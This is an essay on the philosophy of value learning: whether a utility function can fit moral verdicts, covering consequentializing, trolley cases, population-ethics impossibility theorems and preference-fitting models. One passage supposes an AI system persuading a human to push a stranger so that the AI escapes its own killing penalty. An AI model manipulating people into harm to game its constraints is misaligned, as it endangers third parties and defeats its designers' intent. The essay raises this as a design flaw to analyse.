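The usual verdicts on the trolley cases are that a bystander may divert the trolley towards one worker to save five, but may not push a stranger off the footbridge to save five. Suppose a learner scores futures only by the number of deaths, with u(1) for one death and u(5) for five. If diverting is permissible, one death must be at least as good as five, so u(1) ≥ u(5). If pushing is wrong, letting five people die must be better than pushing, so u(5) > u(1), which contradicts the first condition.

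More answers won't help, because the death counts in the two cases really are the same. The learner needs a feature that differs between them. One candidate is whether the agent kills somebody as a means, which is to say, uses the victim to achieve the goal. The stranger's body is what stops the trolley, whereas the worker on the side track plays no part in saving the five, who would be just as safe if that track were empty. If each person killed as a means adds a penalty of k, measured in deaths, the function becomes

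u = −(deaths) − k × (people killed as a means).

Diverting the trolley scores −1 and leaving it scores −5, whatever k is. Pushing the stranger scores −1 − k and refraining scores −5, so refraining scores higher when k is above 4. Any such k fits both verdicts.

But suppose five people on five other bridges are each about to push a stranger in front of an empty trolley, to save the trolley from damage. A bystander can stop all five, but only by pushing a sixth stranger. Pushing scores −1 − k and refraining scores −5 − 5k. With k at 10, that is −11 against −55, so the function ranks pushing higher, and a larger penalty widens the gap. Most people who believe in a constraint against using others this way think the bystander should refuse, even though more people will then die in the way the constraint forbids. Robert Nozick made this objection in 1974 to a "utilitarianism of rights", which treats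 violations of rights as something to minimise.

### Building the act into the outcome

Adding a penalty for using people is an example of what philosophers call consequentializing. Consequentialism here is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialize a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism give the same verdicts. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, its consequentialist counterpart counts a broken promise as a bad consequence.

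The recipe requires outcomes to be histories instead of world states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to include in an act's outcome everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, even the act itself.

Histories alone don't solve the problem of the five other bridges, because the function already uses them and counts every killing alike, whoever does it. The usual solution is an agent-relative ranking, which differs from one agent to another. For agent i, the function becomes

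uᵢ = −(deaths) − k × (people whom i kills as a means).

In the bystander's own ranking, each killing by someone else now counts as one death and carries no penalty. Pushing the sixth stranger scores −1 − k and refraining scores −5. The bystander therefore refrains if k is above 4, as on the original footbridge, so one formula fits all three verdicts.

A learner could not distinguish the agent-neutral function from the agent-relative one using the switch and footbridge cases. The bystander is the only person in those cases who might kill anyone, so the two functions give identical scores. To tell them apart, a survey has to include cases where one person can prevent killings by others.

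The agent-relative function also has a loophole. Suppose an AI system on the footbridge could persuade a human bystander to push the stranger. The human would do the killing, so the system would avoid the penalty for killing. Its function would score persuasion at −1 and doing nothing at −5, so it would persuade the bystander. Its developers could extend the penalty to killings that the system encourages, but they would then have to decide how much encouragement counts.

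Christopher Howard raises a related objection, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If killing is wrong because the agent should prefer not to be a killer, the constraint against killing seems to rest on a self-indulgent concern for clean hands rather than on the victim. Douglas Portmore, who wrote the encyclopedia entry and defends consequentializing, replies that the preference can itself rest on a duty to respect the victim. This may answer Howard, but a learner that fits only the preference would still have the loophole.

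People also disagree about an agent's own future acts. Suppose someone can avoid pushing five strangers next week only by pushing one today. The agent-relative function counts all of that person's killings, so it ranks pushing today higher. Anyone who thinks this is wrong needs a ranking that depends on the time as well as the agent, which Dreier proposed, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But a time-dependent ranking doesn't suit every constraint. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore thinks it is permissible to break a promise to help a friend move if doing so prevents you from breaking five similar promises later.

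### How large should the penalty be?

The trolley verdicts imply only that k, the added penalty for killing someone as a means, is above 4. That is enough to settle those cases but not to make decisions under risk. Suppose a system could save one life for certain by testing a drug on an unwilling patient, with a 2% chance of killing the patient. If that death counts as killing someone as a means, the expected loss is 0.02 × (1 + k), which is equivalent to 0.12 deaths if k is 5 and about 10 if k is 500. Since the test saves one life, the system would run it if k is 5 but not if k is 500.

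No finite penalty produces an absolute ban. With k at 10, the function ranks pushing the stranger above not pushing once more than eleven lives depend on it. Some people accept such a threshold, but someone who thinks that pushing is always wrong needs an infinite penalty, or a function that ranks outcomes by killings first and uses deaths only to break ties. Either violates the continuity axiom, since even the smallest chance of killing someone as a means would outweigh any number of lives.

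Portmore describes a way to soften such a ban by building exceptions into it. For example, the ban might cover only risks that are too large for the number of lives they would save. The learner then has to find out where people draw that line, which is much the same task as estimating k.

### Theories that no single ranking can match

In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Portmore argued that consequentializing works for any plausible theory. Brown set out to show that it has limits. In Brown's model, a choice consists of an agent and a finite list of possible worlds, each of them a complete history. A moral theory says which of those worlds the agent may choose. The theory counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that the right choices are always the ones at the top. Brown proves that this is so if and only if the theory meets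 three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two agents face the same list of worlds, the same choices are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that also includes x.

A constraint against violating rights is incompatible with agent neutrality. Suppose that Ann violates somebody's rights in world X and Bob doesn't, and that the reverse is true in world Y. If everyone's duty is to avoid violating rights themselves, Ann should choose Y and Bob should choose X. Brown thinks only that such theories give different people different things to maximise, not that they are incoherent.

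An absolute ban can create dilemmas. If violating a right is always wrong, and every option someone has violates one, then every option is wrong.

Brown's example of a theory that breaks dominance is a version of utilitarianism on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best alternative. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units of well-being, the cut-off is 96, so the 100 option is right and the 80 option is wrong. If we replace the 120 option with one that produces 60, the cut-off falls to 80, and the 100 and 80 options are both right. The 80 option goes from wrong to right even though the 100 option is available in both choices.

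The kidney example shows how the conditions combine to produce a ranking. The judge favoured Ben over Ada, Carl over Ben and Ada over Carl. If each verdict means that choosing the other patient would be wrong, dominance makes it wrong to choose Ada whenever Ben is available, Ben whenever Carl is, and Carl whenever Ada is. With all three on the list, every choice is wrong, which is a dilemma. So the judge has to violate dominance or accept a dilemma, and a theory that does neither can't contain a cycle.

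Giving up agent neutrality matters less for value learning than for defining consequentialism. If we hold the agent fixed, Brown's proof still works with the other two conditions and produces a complete and transitive ranking for that agent. An AI system could maximise that ranking even if everyone else should maximise something different.

### Permissions and the replies to Brown

Violations of dominance are harder for a maximiser to avoid, because ordinary moral permissions produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with a severe headache who has one aspirin and is with a stranger who has a mild headache. Taking the aspirin would relieve more pain, but giving it away also seems permissible.

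A single ranking can allow both keeping the aspirin and giving it to the stranger only by scoring them equally. Now suppose the person also has a fast-acting aspirin that would help the stranger more, and may use only one of the two pills. Keeping a pill is still permissible, and so is giving the fast one. But giving the slow one seems wrong, since giving the fast one requires no greater sacrifice. The ranking would have to score keeping a pill equal to giving either one, while scoring giving the fast one above giving the slow one.

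Portmore's solution uses two rankings. For example, one could rank outcomes by everybody's welfare, with extra weight on the agent's own, and the other by only the welfare of other people. An act is wrong if some alternative ranks higher on both. Keeping a pill ranks highest on the first and giving the fast pill ranks highest on the second, so both are permissible. Giving the slow pill is wrong because giving the fast one ranks higher on both. Brown would not call this consequentialism, since it doesn't maximise a single thing. The disagreement is partly about what counts as consequentialism, but a system built to maximise one score can't use two rankings without a further rule for choosing among permissible acts.

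Dreier concedes that consequentialism can't reproduce dilemmas, but thinks a theory containing them is implausible. *Structures of normative theories* (Dreier, 1993) argues that whether a theory is agent-neutral or agent-centred matters more than whether it is consequentialist. Dreier later went further and suggested that two theories with the same verdicts are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

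Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that Dreier and Portmore can't both be right. Portmore recommends consequentializing because the new theory is more attractive than the original, which is impossible if, as Dreier holds, they are the same theory. Schroeder also objects that moral theories explain their verdicts, so two theories can agree that a lie is wrong and still differ. A consequentialist might say that the lie is wrong because it makes the world worse, and a Kantian that it is wrong because it fails to respect the person who hears it.

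If two theories agreed about every possible case, a system that acted on either would behave the same way, and the difference in explanation wouldn't matter to anyone the system affects. But a learner has verdicts on only some cases, and the explanation affects how those verdicts extend to the rest.

### A function that fits every verdict

Suppose a researcher collects verdicts on 20 dilemmas with two options each, and describes every option so finely that no two share a feature. "Pushing a stranger off a footbridge on a Tuesday" and "diverting a trolley at a junction" are then separate outcomes. Scoring each chosen option 1 and each rejected option 0 fits all the verdicts, but the same method would fit any of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of answers. The resulting function is self-consistent but gives no guidance about a twenty-first dilemma.

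The function with a single penalty k for using someone to save others makes predictions that a researcher can test. If someone refuses to push the stranger to save five people, the function predicts that they would also refuse to kill a patient whose organs could save five, since both acts use the victim to save others. It also predicts that someone who won't push to save fifty people won't push to save ten. A separate penalty for pushing people off bridges would fit the footbridge verdict equally well, but it wouldn't predict whether someone would kill the patient.

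Philosophers have made much the same complaint. Nozick called consequentialized theories gimmicky, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that they can seem so if philosophers simply derive the ranking from the verdicts. Hurley (2022) argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* that a consequentialized version of Kantian ethics or virtue ethics gets some verdicts wrong if it leaves out features that matter in those theories, but is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism if it includes them all.

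Portmore replies that people have independent views about which outcomes someone should prefer, so we don't have to infer the ranking from verdicts about acts. Suppose Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and my child is in the smaller group. I may think that Sergio ought to save the larger group, but that I should prefer my child to survive. Portmore would adjust judgements about acts and preferences until they fit together, giving up some of either kind if necessary.

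This suggests a test for value learning. Researchers could ask people separately what an agent should do and which outcome that agent should hope for, then check whether a function fitted to one set of answers predicts the other. If it didn't, they would know that the verdicts on acts were not evidence about the value of futures.

A ranking can also be useful without being the true explanation of anything. The philosopher Seth Lazar expresses duties as rankings to work out what they imply when the facts are uncertain, which a value learner also needs to do. Schroeder warns that the format has drawbacks, even for people who know that it is only a format. For example, health economists use a measure of lost healthy life, the disability-adjusted life year, which can be modified to account for how benefits are distributed. Most people think that distribution matters, but health economists rarely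 modify the measure because the simple sum is the default and any change needs a strong case.

A single scale can also hide distinctions. Schroeder gives the example of a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people would say the doctor acted wrongly but the result was better. A consequentialized ranking has to put this result below every permissible alternative, perhaps close to the result of giving slightly too little to charity. Anyone who used the scores to decide which outcomes to hope for would wrongly hope that the children went unvaccinated.

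### Dilemmas without inconsistent principles

Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a theory can imply that every option in a situation is wrong without contradicting itself. In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen describes David, who promised to call his wife at exactly 5pm and then, forgetting this, promised to call a friend at the same time. He ought to make each call, but he can't make both.

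To derive a contradiction, we need extra premises. The usual ones are that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do what they can't. Together these imply that David can make both calls, which is false. But neither premise is a truth of logic, and Williams rejected the first in a 1965 paper.

Williams compared moral conflicts to conflicts between desires. If two of a person's beliefs can't both be true, at least one is mistaken and the person has reason to drop it. But acting on one of two conflicting desires doesn't show that anything was wrong with the other, and it makes sense to regret what was lost. In 1980 Marcus defined a set of moral principles as consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people could obey them all. "Keep your promises" is consistent by this definition, because David could have kept both promises if he had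 made them for different times. For Marcus, the possibility of dilemmas gives people a reason to arrange their lives to avoid such conflicts.

If they are right, someone who judges that David does wrong whichever call he makes may have no principle to revise. A utility function can represent part of this judgement by subtracting points for each broken promise, so that both calls score badly. That may be enough to account for regret. Portmore argues that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still regret breaking it, because they should also have cared about keeping promises. But at least one option still gets the highest score, so the function can't reproduce the verdict that every option is wrong.

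Some philosophers have tried to reproduce that verdict by changing the ranking. One proposal is to let the ranking form a cycle, so that every option loses to another. Another is to leave the options unranked and count unranked options as wrong. Suikkanen objects that the second proposal creates dilemmas where there are none. Suppose that keeping promises and avoiding harm are incomparable, which would explain why it can be a dilemma whether to break a promise to a friend or cause the friend considerable pain. Then it should also be a dilemma whether to meet a friend at a café, as promised, if a demon will respond by inflicting 20 years of agony on her, and nobody thinks it is. We could say that the two values are incomparable only within a certain range, but the only apparent support for this is the verdicts it was meant to explain.

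Some evidence suggests that ordinary people make judgements of the kind Williams described. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting the train would save the four but kill a fifth miner. Participants said whether diverting it was permissible and whether the agent should do it. Of the 333 who called it impermissible, 89 said the agent should do it anyway.

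Chen and Xie suggest these people may have thought that the duty to save lives overrides the ban on killing without cancelling it. Some may have misread a question.

### Whose act does the function score?

Chen and Xie mainly wanted to find out whether the verdict depends on who is acting. Each participant read one of four versions of the story, in which the agent was a human repairman, a repair robot, a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, or the engineers themselves, who had to decide what to program the robot to do.

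| Whose act participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The differences between the repairman and the robot were small enough to be chance. Support for diverting the train dropped most clearly when the story mentioned programming. Compared with the plain robot, support was 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot and 13.4 points lower for the engineers. The engineers also scored about 8 points below the repairman on both questions, but those differences were borderline statistically significant.

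A majority favoured diverting the train in all four versions, so a learner that used only the majority verdict would get the same answer each time. But if the learner fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the "should" answers, the gap in utility between diverting the train and leaving it would be 1.31 for the plain robot and 0.63 for the engineers, although the same people live and die in both versions.

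Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to letting a machine make such a decision at all. In written comments, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot mainly objected that robots are not moral agents, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the plain robot. A language model sorted the comments, and the researchers treat this analysis as tentative.

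If people object to a policy, the engineers' act differs from the repairman's, and the utility function should describe it differently. But an objection to policies can't easily explain why people judged the two robots differently. Somebody must have programmed the plain robot too, so mentioning the engineers may only have drawn attention to a fact already in the case. If so, it is unclear whether the change in judgement is a framing effect or the result of being better informed.

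Chen and Xie conclude that developers have to choose between three targets: how people think a human should act, how they think a machine should act, and how they think someone should program a machine. They tested only one dilemma, in which the victim's death was a side effect, and didn't specify whether the engineers wrote rules or trained the robot on data, so the gaps could be different in other cases. In earlier research on footbridge-style dilemmas, people were more willing for a robot to make the sacrifice than for a human to make it.

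With an agent-relative function, the choice of agent can reverse the decision. Suppose a company has programmed six robots, and five malfunction. Each of the five is about to push somebody off a bridge to stop an empty trolley, and the sixth can prevent this only by pushing somebody itself. With k at 10, if the function treats the sixth robot as the agent, pushing scores −11 and refraining scores −5, so the robot refrains. If the function treats everything the robots do as the engineers' act, refraining scores −55, so the robot pushes.

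## Does careful reflection remove the contradictions?

Moral philosophers might seem ideal people for a value learner to learn from, because they know the standard dilemmas, have often thought about them for years, and are trained to spot inconsistencies. If contradictions mostly come from haste and inexperience, philosophers' verdicts should contain fewer of them than other people's.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants rated how morally good or bad various acts were, including diverting the trolley and pushing the stranger. Among philosophers, 54% rated the two acts the same if they saw diverting first, and 73% did if they saw pushing first. The figures for other academics were 55% and 71%. People who have just condemned pushing tend to condemn diverting too, but people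 who have just approved of diverting don't usually approve of pushing.

The order also affected which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect, which could justify the extra penalty k on killing someone as a means. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012), 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen the switch first, and 46% if they had seen the footbridge first. The study also varied the order of two cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who doesn't. When the order of both pairs favoured drawing distinctions, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when the order of both favoured treating the cases alike. Some philosophers seem to have picked a principle to fit the verdicts they had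 just given.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tried to remove these effects. The participants were 497 philosophers and 921 other people with graduate degrees. Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest.

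Reflection led fewer people to rate the two trolley acts the same, but it didn't detectably reduce the effect of order. Across all participants, 24% rated pushing and diverting the same if they saw the switch case first, and 45% if they saw it second. For those who saw a version in which a lever drops the stranger through a trapdoor, the figures were 46% and 70%. Philosophers who specialised in ethics or said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected by order.

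Philosophers were also as sensitive to wording as non-philosophers. In problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease case, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when the question described how many people would die, and 32% did when it described how many would be saved. For non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. But the order of the trolley cases no longer clearly affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect (59% did in one order and 62% in the other). The evidence that order changes their principles is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts.

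Later work is slightly more favourable to experts. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five framing effects on ethicists and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier could make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, while the ethicists' answers showed no significant difference. But the disease-style wording still affected the ethicists, and their overall advantage was small enough to be due to chance. In a discussion below the article, Wiegmann accepted that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for the number of effects tested.

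In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen objects that such experiments take cases out of the setting in which philosophers use them. A philosopher normally considers a case to test a particular hypothesis, compares it with related cases, and revises the verdict when colleagues criticise it. Kauppinen also complains that Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked how bad each act was, not whether it was permissible. But another experiment that Kauppinen describes, by Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer, did ask ethicists whether pushing was acceptable in the footbridge case. Of those who saw that case first, 32% accepted pushing, compared with 55% of those who had already seen a more complicated case with six options.

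Kauppinen may be right about how philosophers work, but a learner that surveys them would get only their survey answers. To benefit from their expertise, it would need the verdicts they reach after argument and criticism.

These results are also consistent with some people having stable verdicts. A difference of 19 percentage points between the two orders could arise if only about one philosopher in five would answer differently when the order changed. Researchers might therefore be able to find judges whose verdicts never change. But some of the verdicts that people hold most firmly can't all come from one ranking.

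### The mere addition paradox

The best-known example comes from population ethics, which compares futures that contain different numbers of people. Derek Parfit presented it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose we measure how good a life is for the person living it, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad, and compare three populations:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
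| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 billion people at 100 | 100 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 1 billion at 100 and 1 billion at 20 | 120 billion | 60 |
| B | 2 billion at 70 | 140 billion | 70 |

Many people make the following judgements:

- A+ is no worse than A. The extra people have lives worth living, and their existence doesn't harm anyone.
- B is better than A+. It has more welfare in total and on average, and everyone gets an equal share.
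- A is better than B. It is better for everyone to have a wonderful life than for twice as many people to have a noticeably poorer one.

A utility function would need u(A+) ≥ u(A), u(B) > u(A+) and u(A) > u(B), which again makes u(A) greater than itself. Thinking harder removes the conflict only if people give up one of the judgements.

Some people will happily give up the last one, since a life at 70 is still good. But we can repeat the steps. Suppose each round doubles the population by adding people at a fifth of the current welfare level, then puts everyone at 70% of the level the round started with. If each step is acceptable, each round produces a better population, so the population after 13 rounds, about 8 trillion people with a welfare of just under 1, is better than A.

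Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. His formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), is that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

Yew-Kwang Ng turned the paradox into a theorem in 1989. As Spears and Budolfson summarise it in *Repugnant conclusions*, any plausible ranking of populations must imply the repugnant conclusion, sometimes treat adding good lives as making things worse, or sometimes favour an unequal population over an equal one of the same size that has more welfare.

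### An impossibility theorem

The obvious suspect is the judgement that adding people with good lives never makes things worse, and many philosophers have abandoned it. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, shows that this isn't enough. He proves that no complete and transitive ranking of populations by their members' welfare can meet six conditions:

- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in X is better off than everyone in Y, X is better.
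- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are even worse off.
- Minimal non-extreme priority: for some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.
- No repugnant conclusion: some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
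- No sadistic conclusion: adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare.
- No anti-egalitarian conclusion: a perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

To see why they clash, suppose that 100 is a very high welfare level and that 1 to 4 are very low ones. Suppose also that a million people at 100 are at least as good as any number of people at 4 or below, and that n is 1,000. The conditions guarantee only that some such numbers exist, but the argument works the same way with others. Consider five populations:

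| Population | Members |
| --- | --- |
| P | 101,001,000 people at 2 |
| Q | 1,001,000 people at 100 and 100,000,000 at 1 |
| R | 1,001,000 people at 100 and one at −1 |
| S | 1,000,000 people at 100 and 1,001 at 4 |
| T | 1,000,000 people at 100 and 100,001,000 at 3 |

P is at least as good as Q because they are the same size, everyone in P has the same welfare, and P's average is slightly higher (2 against 1.98). Q is at least as good as R because Q adds people with positive welfare to the 1,001,000 people at 100, while R adds a person with negative welfare. R is at least as good as S by minimal non-extreme priority.

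Showing that S is at least as good as T takes longer. By assumption, the million people at 100 on their own are at least as good as 101,001,000 people at 4. That larger population is at least as good as T, because it is the same size as T, perfectly equal, and has a higher average (4 rather than 3.96). So the million on their own are at least as good as T. If adding 1,001 people at 4 doesn't make things worse, S is at least as good as the million, and therefore as T. If it does make things worse, adding far more people at 3 is at least as bad, so S is still at least as good as T.

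By transitivity, P is at least as good as T. But P and T are the same size, and everyone in T is better off than everyone in P, so dominance makes T better than P, which means the six conditions contradict each other.

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves a similar result from five conditions, none of which rules out the repugnant conclusion. One is, roughly, that it can be better to add some excellent lives than to add some lives of terrible suffering along with any number of lives barely worth living. The theorem also allows the ranking to be incomplete. Arrhenius has published other versions, and *Reconstructing Arrhenius* compares six theorems, all of which use a form of dominance, a condition few people would want to give up.

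### From agony to headaches

Similar conflicts arise when the same people exist in every outcome. Suppose one person will suffer a year of agony with a severity of 100. It seems worse for two people to suffer for a year at 90, because the pain is nearly as bad and twice as many people suffer it. It seems worse still for four people to suffer for a year at 81.

After 44 such steps, about 18 trillion people have a mild headache for a year, with a severity of just under 1. If every step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, the headaches are worse than the agony. Many people can't believe this, no matter how many headaches there are.

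This is a spectrum argument. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have used such arguments to challenge transitivity, often with examples in which pain within a single life becomes milder but lasts longer. As with the kidney patients, the comparisons depend on different considerations. Neighbouring cases are similar in severity, so the judgement depends on the number of people. Between the ends of the spectrum, the difference in severity seems to matter more than any difference in numbers.

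The alternative is to reject one of the steps. Then, somewhere between agony and a headache, there is a pain so bad that no number of people suffering a pain 10% milder could be worse than one person suffering it. This would preserve transitivity, but it is hard to see why such a small difference in pain should matter so much. The boundary may be vague, which would explain why nobody can point to the faulty step, but at least one step must still fail.

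### What each way out costs

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, and Arrhenius cites J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg as examples. Total utilitarianism, the simplest theory that implies it, ranks populations by total welfare. It also has an even less attractive implication, that a population of ten billion people at welfare level 100 is worse than one with ten billion people at −100 and slightly more than two trillion at 1. Someone could accept the repugnant conclusion and reject this second implication by giving suffering extra weight, but they would still have to reject one of the conditions in the 2011 theorem.

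Another response is to reject an intuition as unreliable. John Broome distrusts intuitions about very large numbers, and Michael Huemer defends the repugnant conclusion partly by arguing that the intuition against it is mistaken. People probably struggle to imagine trillions of lives. But all three judgements about A, A+ and B involve billions of people, so anyone who rejects only one of them needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to the others. The experiments on philosophers don't provide one, because they tested judgements about trolley and disease cases.

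Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson give up the judgement that adding good lives never makes things worse. On their critical-level theory, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive level. If that level is 50, a life at 20 counts as −30, so A+ is worse than A. But a life at −10 counts as −60, while three lives at 20 count as −90, so adding one person at −10 is better than adding three people at 20. This is an instance of the sadistic conclusion.

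Ng's compromise between total and average welfare has the same problem. It multiplies average welfare by 1 + k + k² + …, with one term for each person and k between 0 and 1, so additional people count for less as the population grows. In Arrhenius's example, k is 0.9 and the population is one person with welfare 100. Adding two people with welfare 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person with welfare −1 gives about 94, so the theory ranks adding the person with a bad life higher.

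Temkin and Rachels would keep the judgements and give up transitivity. No utility function can then represent the ranking, and Temkin has worried that there might be no rational basis for choosing between almost any alternatives. Arrhenius thinks this fear needs more support, but adds that the theorems can be restated in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The restated theorems describe a situation in which every available option is wrong.

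Finally, some populations may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Parfit explored a view of this kind in later work. Incomparability doesn't make the three original judgements consistent, because if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+. To make them consistent, we would have to weaken "A is better than B" to "B is not better than A". A+ and B could then both be incomparable with A, while B remained better than A+.

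Incomparability also blocks the proof of the 2000 theorem, which assumes a complete ranking. Arrhenius doubts that this is a good way to avoid the result, because if welfare is all that matters and we can compare people's welfare, it is unclear why we couldn't compare the populations. Incomparability doesn't help with the 2011 theorem, which doesn't assume a complete ranking.

Philosophers may seek reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles and judgements to fit each other, or divide their confidence among several theories. Neither method can produce a ranking that satisfies all the conditions, because the theorems show that none exists.

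### How a fitted function makes the choice

Philosophers have to defend whichever of these ways out they take, but researchers who fit a utility function can take one without noticing, because the formula they choose may determine which judgement the function contradicts.

We can compare four formulas on A, A+ and B. The critical level is again 50. The last formula is one that Theodore Sider devised but doesn't endorse. When everyone's welfare is positive, it sorts people from best off to worst off and gives each person slightly less weight than the one before. In this example, the second billion people count for 30% as much as the first. The table leaves out factors that don't affect the order:

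| Formula | A | A+ | B | Judgement it contradicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total welfare | 100 | 120 | 140 | A is better than B |
| Average welfare | 100 | 60 | 70 | A+ is no worse than A |
| Critical level | 50 | 20 | 40 | A+ is no worse than A |
| Sider's formula | 100 | 106 | 91 | B is better than A+ |

Surveys about trolleys and kidneys may not help researchers choose between these formulas, because total welfare, average welfare and critical-level theory all rank two options the same way if both involve the same number of people. A researcher who picks total welfare because sums are easy to compute would fit such cases equally well, but would also commit the system to the repugnant conclusion.

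A more flexible function that gives each option its own utility avoids this problem, but its ranking depends on which questions researchers ask. Suppose they ask 100 people about each of the 44 steps from agony to headaches, and at each step 90% say that the milder pain for more people is worse. In a Bradley-Terry model, each step has a utility gap of about 2.2, so the agony and the headaches are about 97 apart. The model predicts with near certainty that people will call the headaches worse than the agony, although nobody has been asked to compare them.

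If the researchers add that question and 95 out of 100 people say the agony is worse, the best fit reverses the whole ranking, so it contradicts the 90% majority at all 44 steps. If only 85 people say so, the best fit keeps the majority verdict at every step and contradicts those 85 people instead.

A Bradley-Terry fit depends only on the total number of times people prefer each option. People prefer each middle option exactly half the time, so the direction of the ranking depends on the totals for the two ends. If 95 people call the agony worse, people prefer the headaches in 105 of their 200 comparisons and the agony in 95 of its 200. If 85 people do, these numbers swap. In both cases the fitted gap at each step is only about 0.004, which correctly reflects the conflict in the answers. But a system that picks the option with the highest utility ignores the size of the gap, so ten people's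 answers to one question would determine whether it prevented the agony or the headaches.

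## Can the contradictions be averaged out as noise?

In the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models, each answer reflects a true difference in utility plus a random error. If that's right, cycles in the data are measurement error, and researchers can remove them by collecting more answers.

Sometimes they can. Suppose someone thinks option A is slightly better than option B, but picks A only 60% of the time. A single answer will be wrong 40% of the time, the majority of 25 independent answers about 15% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2% of the time.

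Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove when averaging out noise works for a whole ranking. The errors must be independent and have the same distribution for every option, and a technical condition must also hold. With unlimited answers, the fitted function then ranks the options by their average utility.

In a small computer experiment, a neural network learned to score the items in a list from simulated choices between pairs. The network still recovered the correct order when 10% of the choices were random. When the choices contained a loop, it recovered roughly the right order but gave the items near the loop scores that were closer together. The experimenter suggested that these closer scores might be correct, since people who can't reliably tell two outcomes apart may value them about equally. However, firm preferences that form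 a loop also produce nearly equal scores. The simulation also started from a correct order, whereas people's moral verdicts may have no such order behind them.

### Splitting preferences into two parts

Hodge decomposition measures how much of a set of preferences a utility function can explain. Jiang, Lim and colleagues adapted it from geometry in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). It starts with a number for each pair of options that measures how strongly people favour one over the other, such as the log-odds, and splits these numbers into differences between utilities and a remainder made up of cycles. The split is unique, and a standard least-squares calculation finds it.

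If people have compared every pair equally often, an option's utility is its average log-odds against all the options, counting 0 for the comparison with itself. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. These match the earlier example in which 73%, 73% and 60% of people chose the first option. The utilities are

u(A) = (0 + 1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.47

u(B) = (−1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0

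u(C) = (−0.4 − 1 + 0) / 3 = −0.47.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Difference in utility | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 0.93 | −0.53 |

The remainders form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A by 0.53 each. The squared log-odds add up to 2.16 and the squared remainders to 0.85, so the cycle accounts for about 40% of the squared log-odds total.

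This doesn't mean that 40% of people have cyclic preferences. Both models assume that errors are equally large for every pair, but if A and C are harder to compare than the other pairs, people will make more errors on that pair, which could explain the result.

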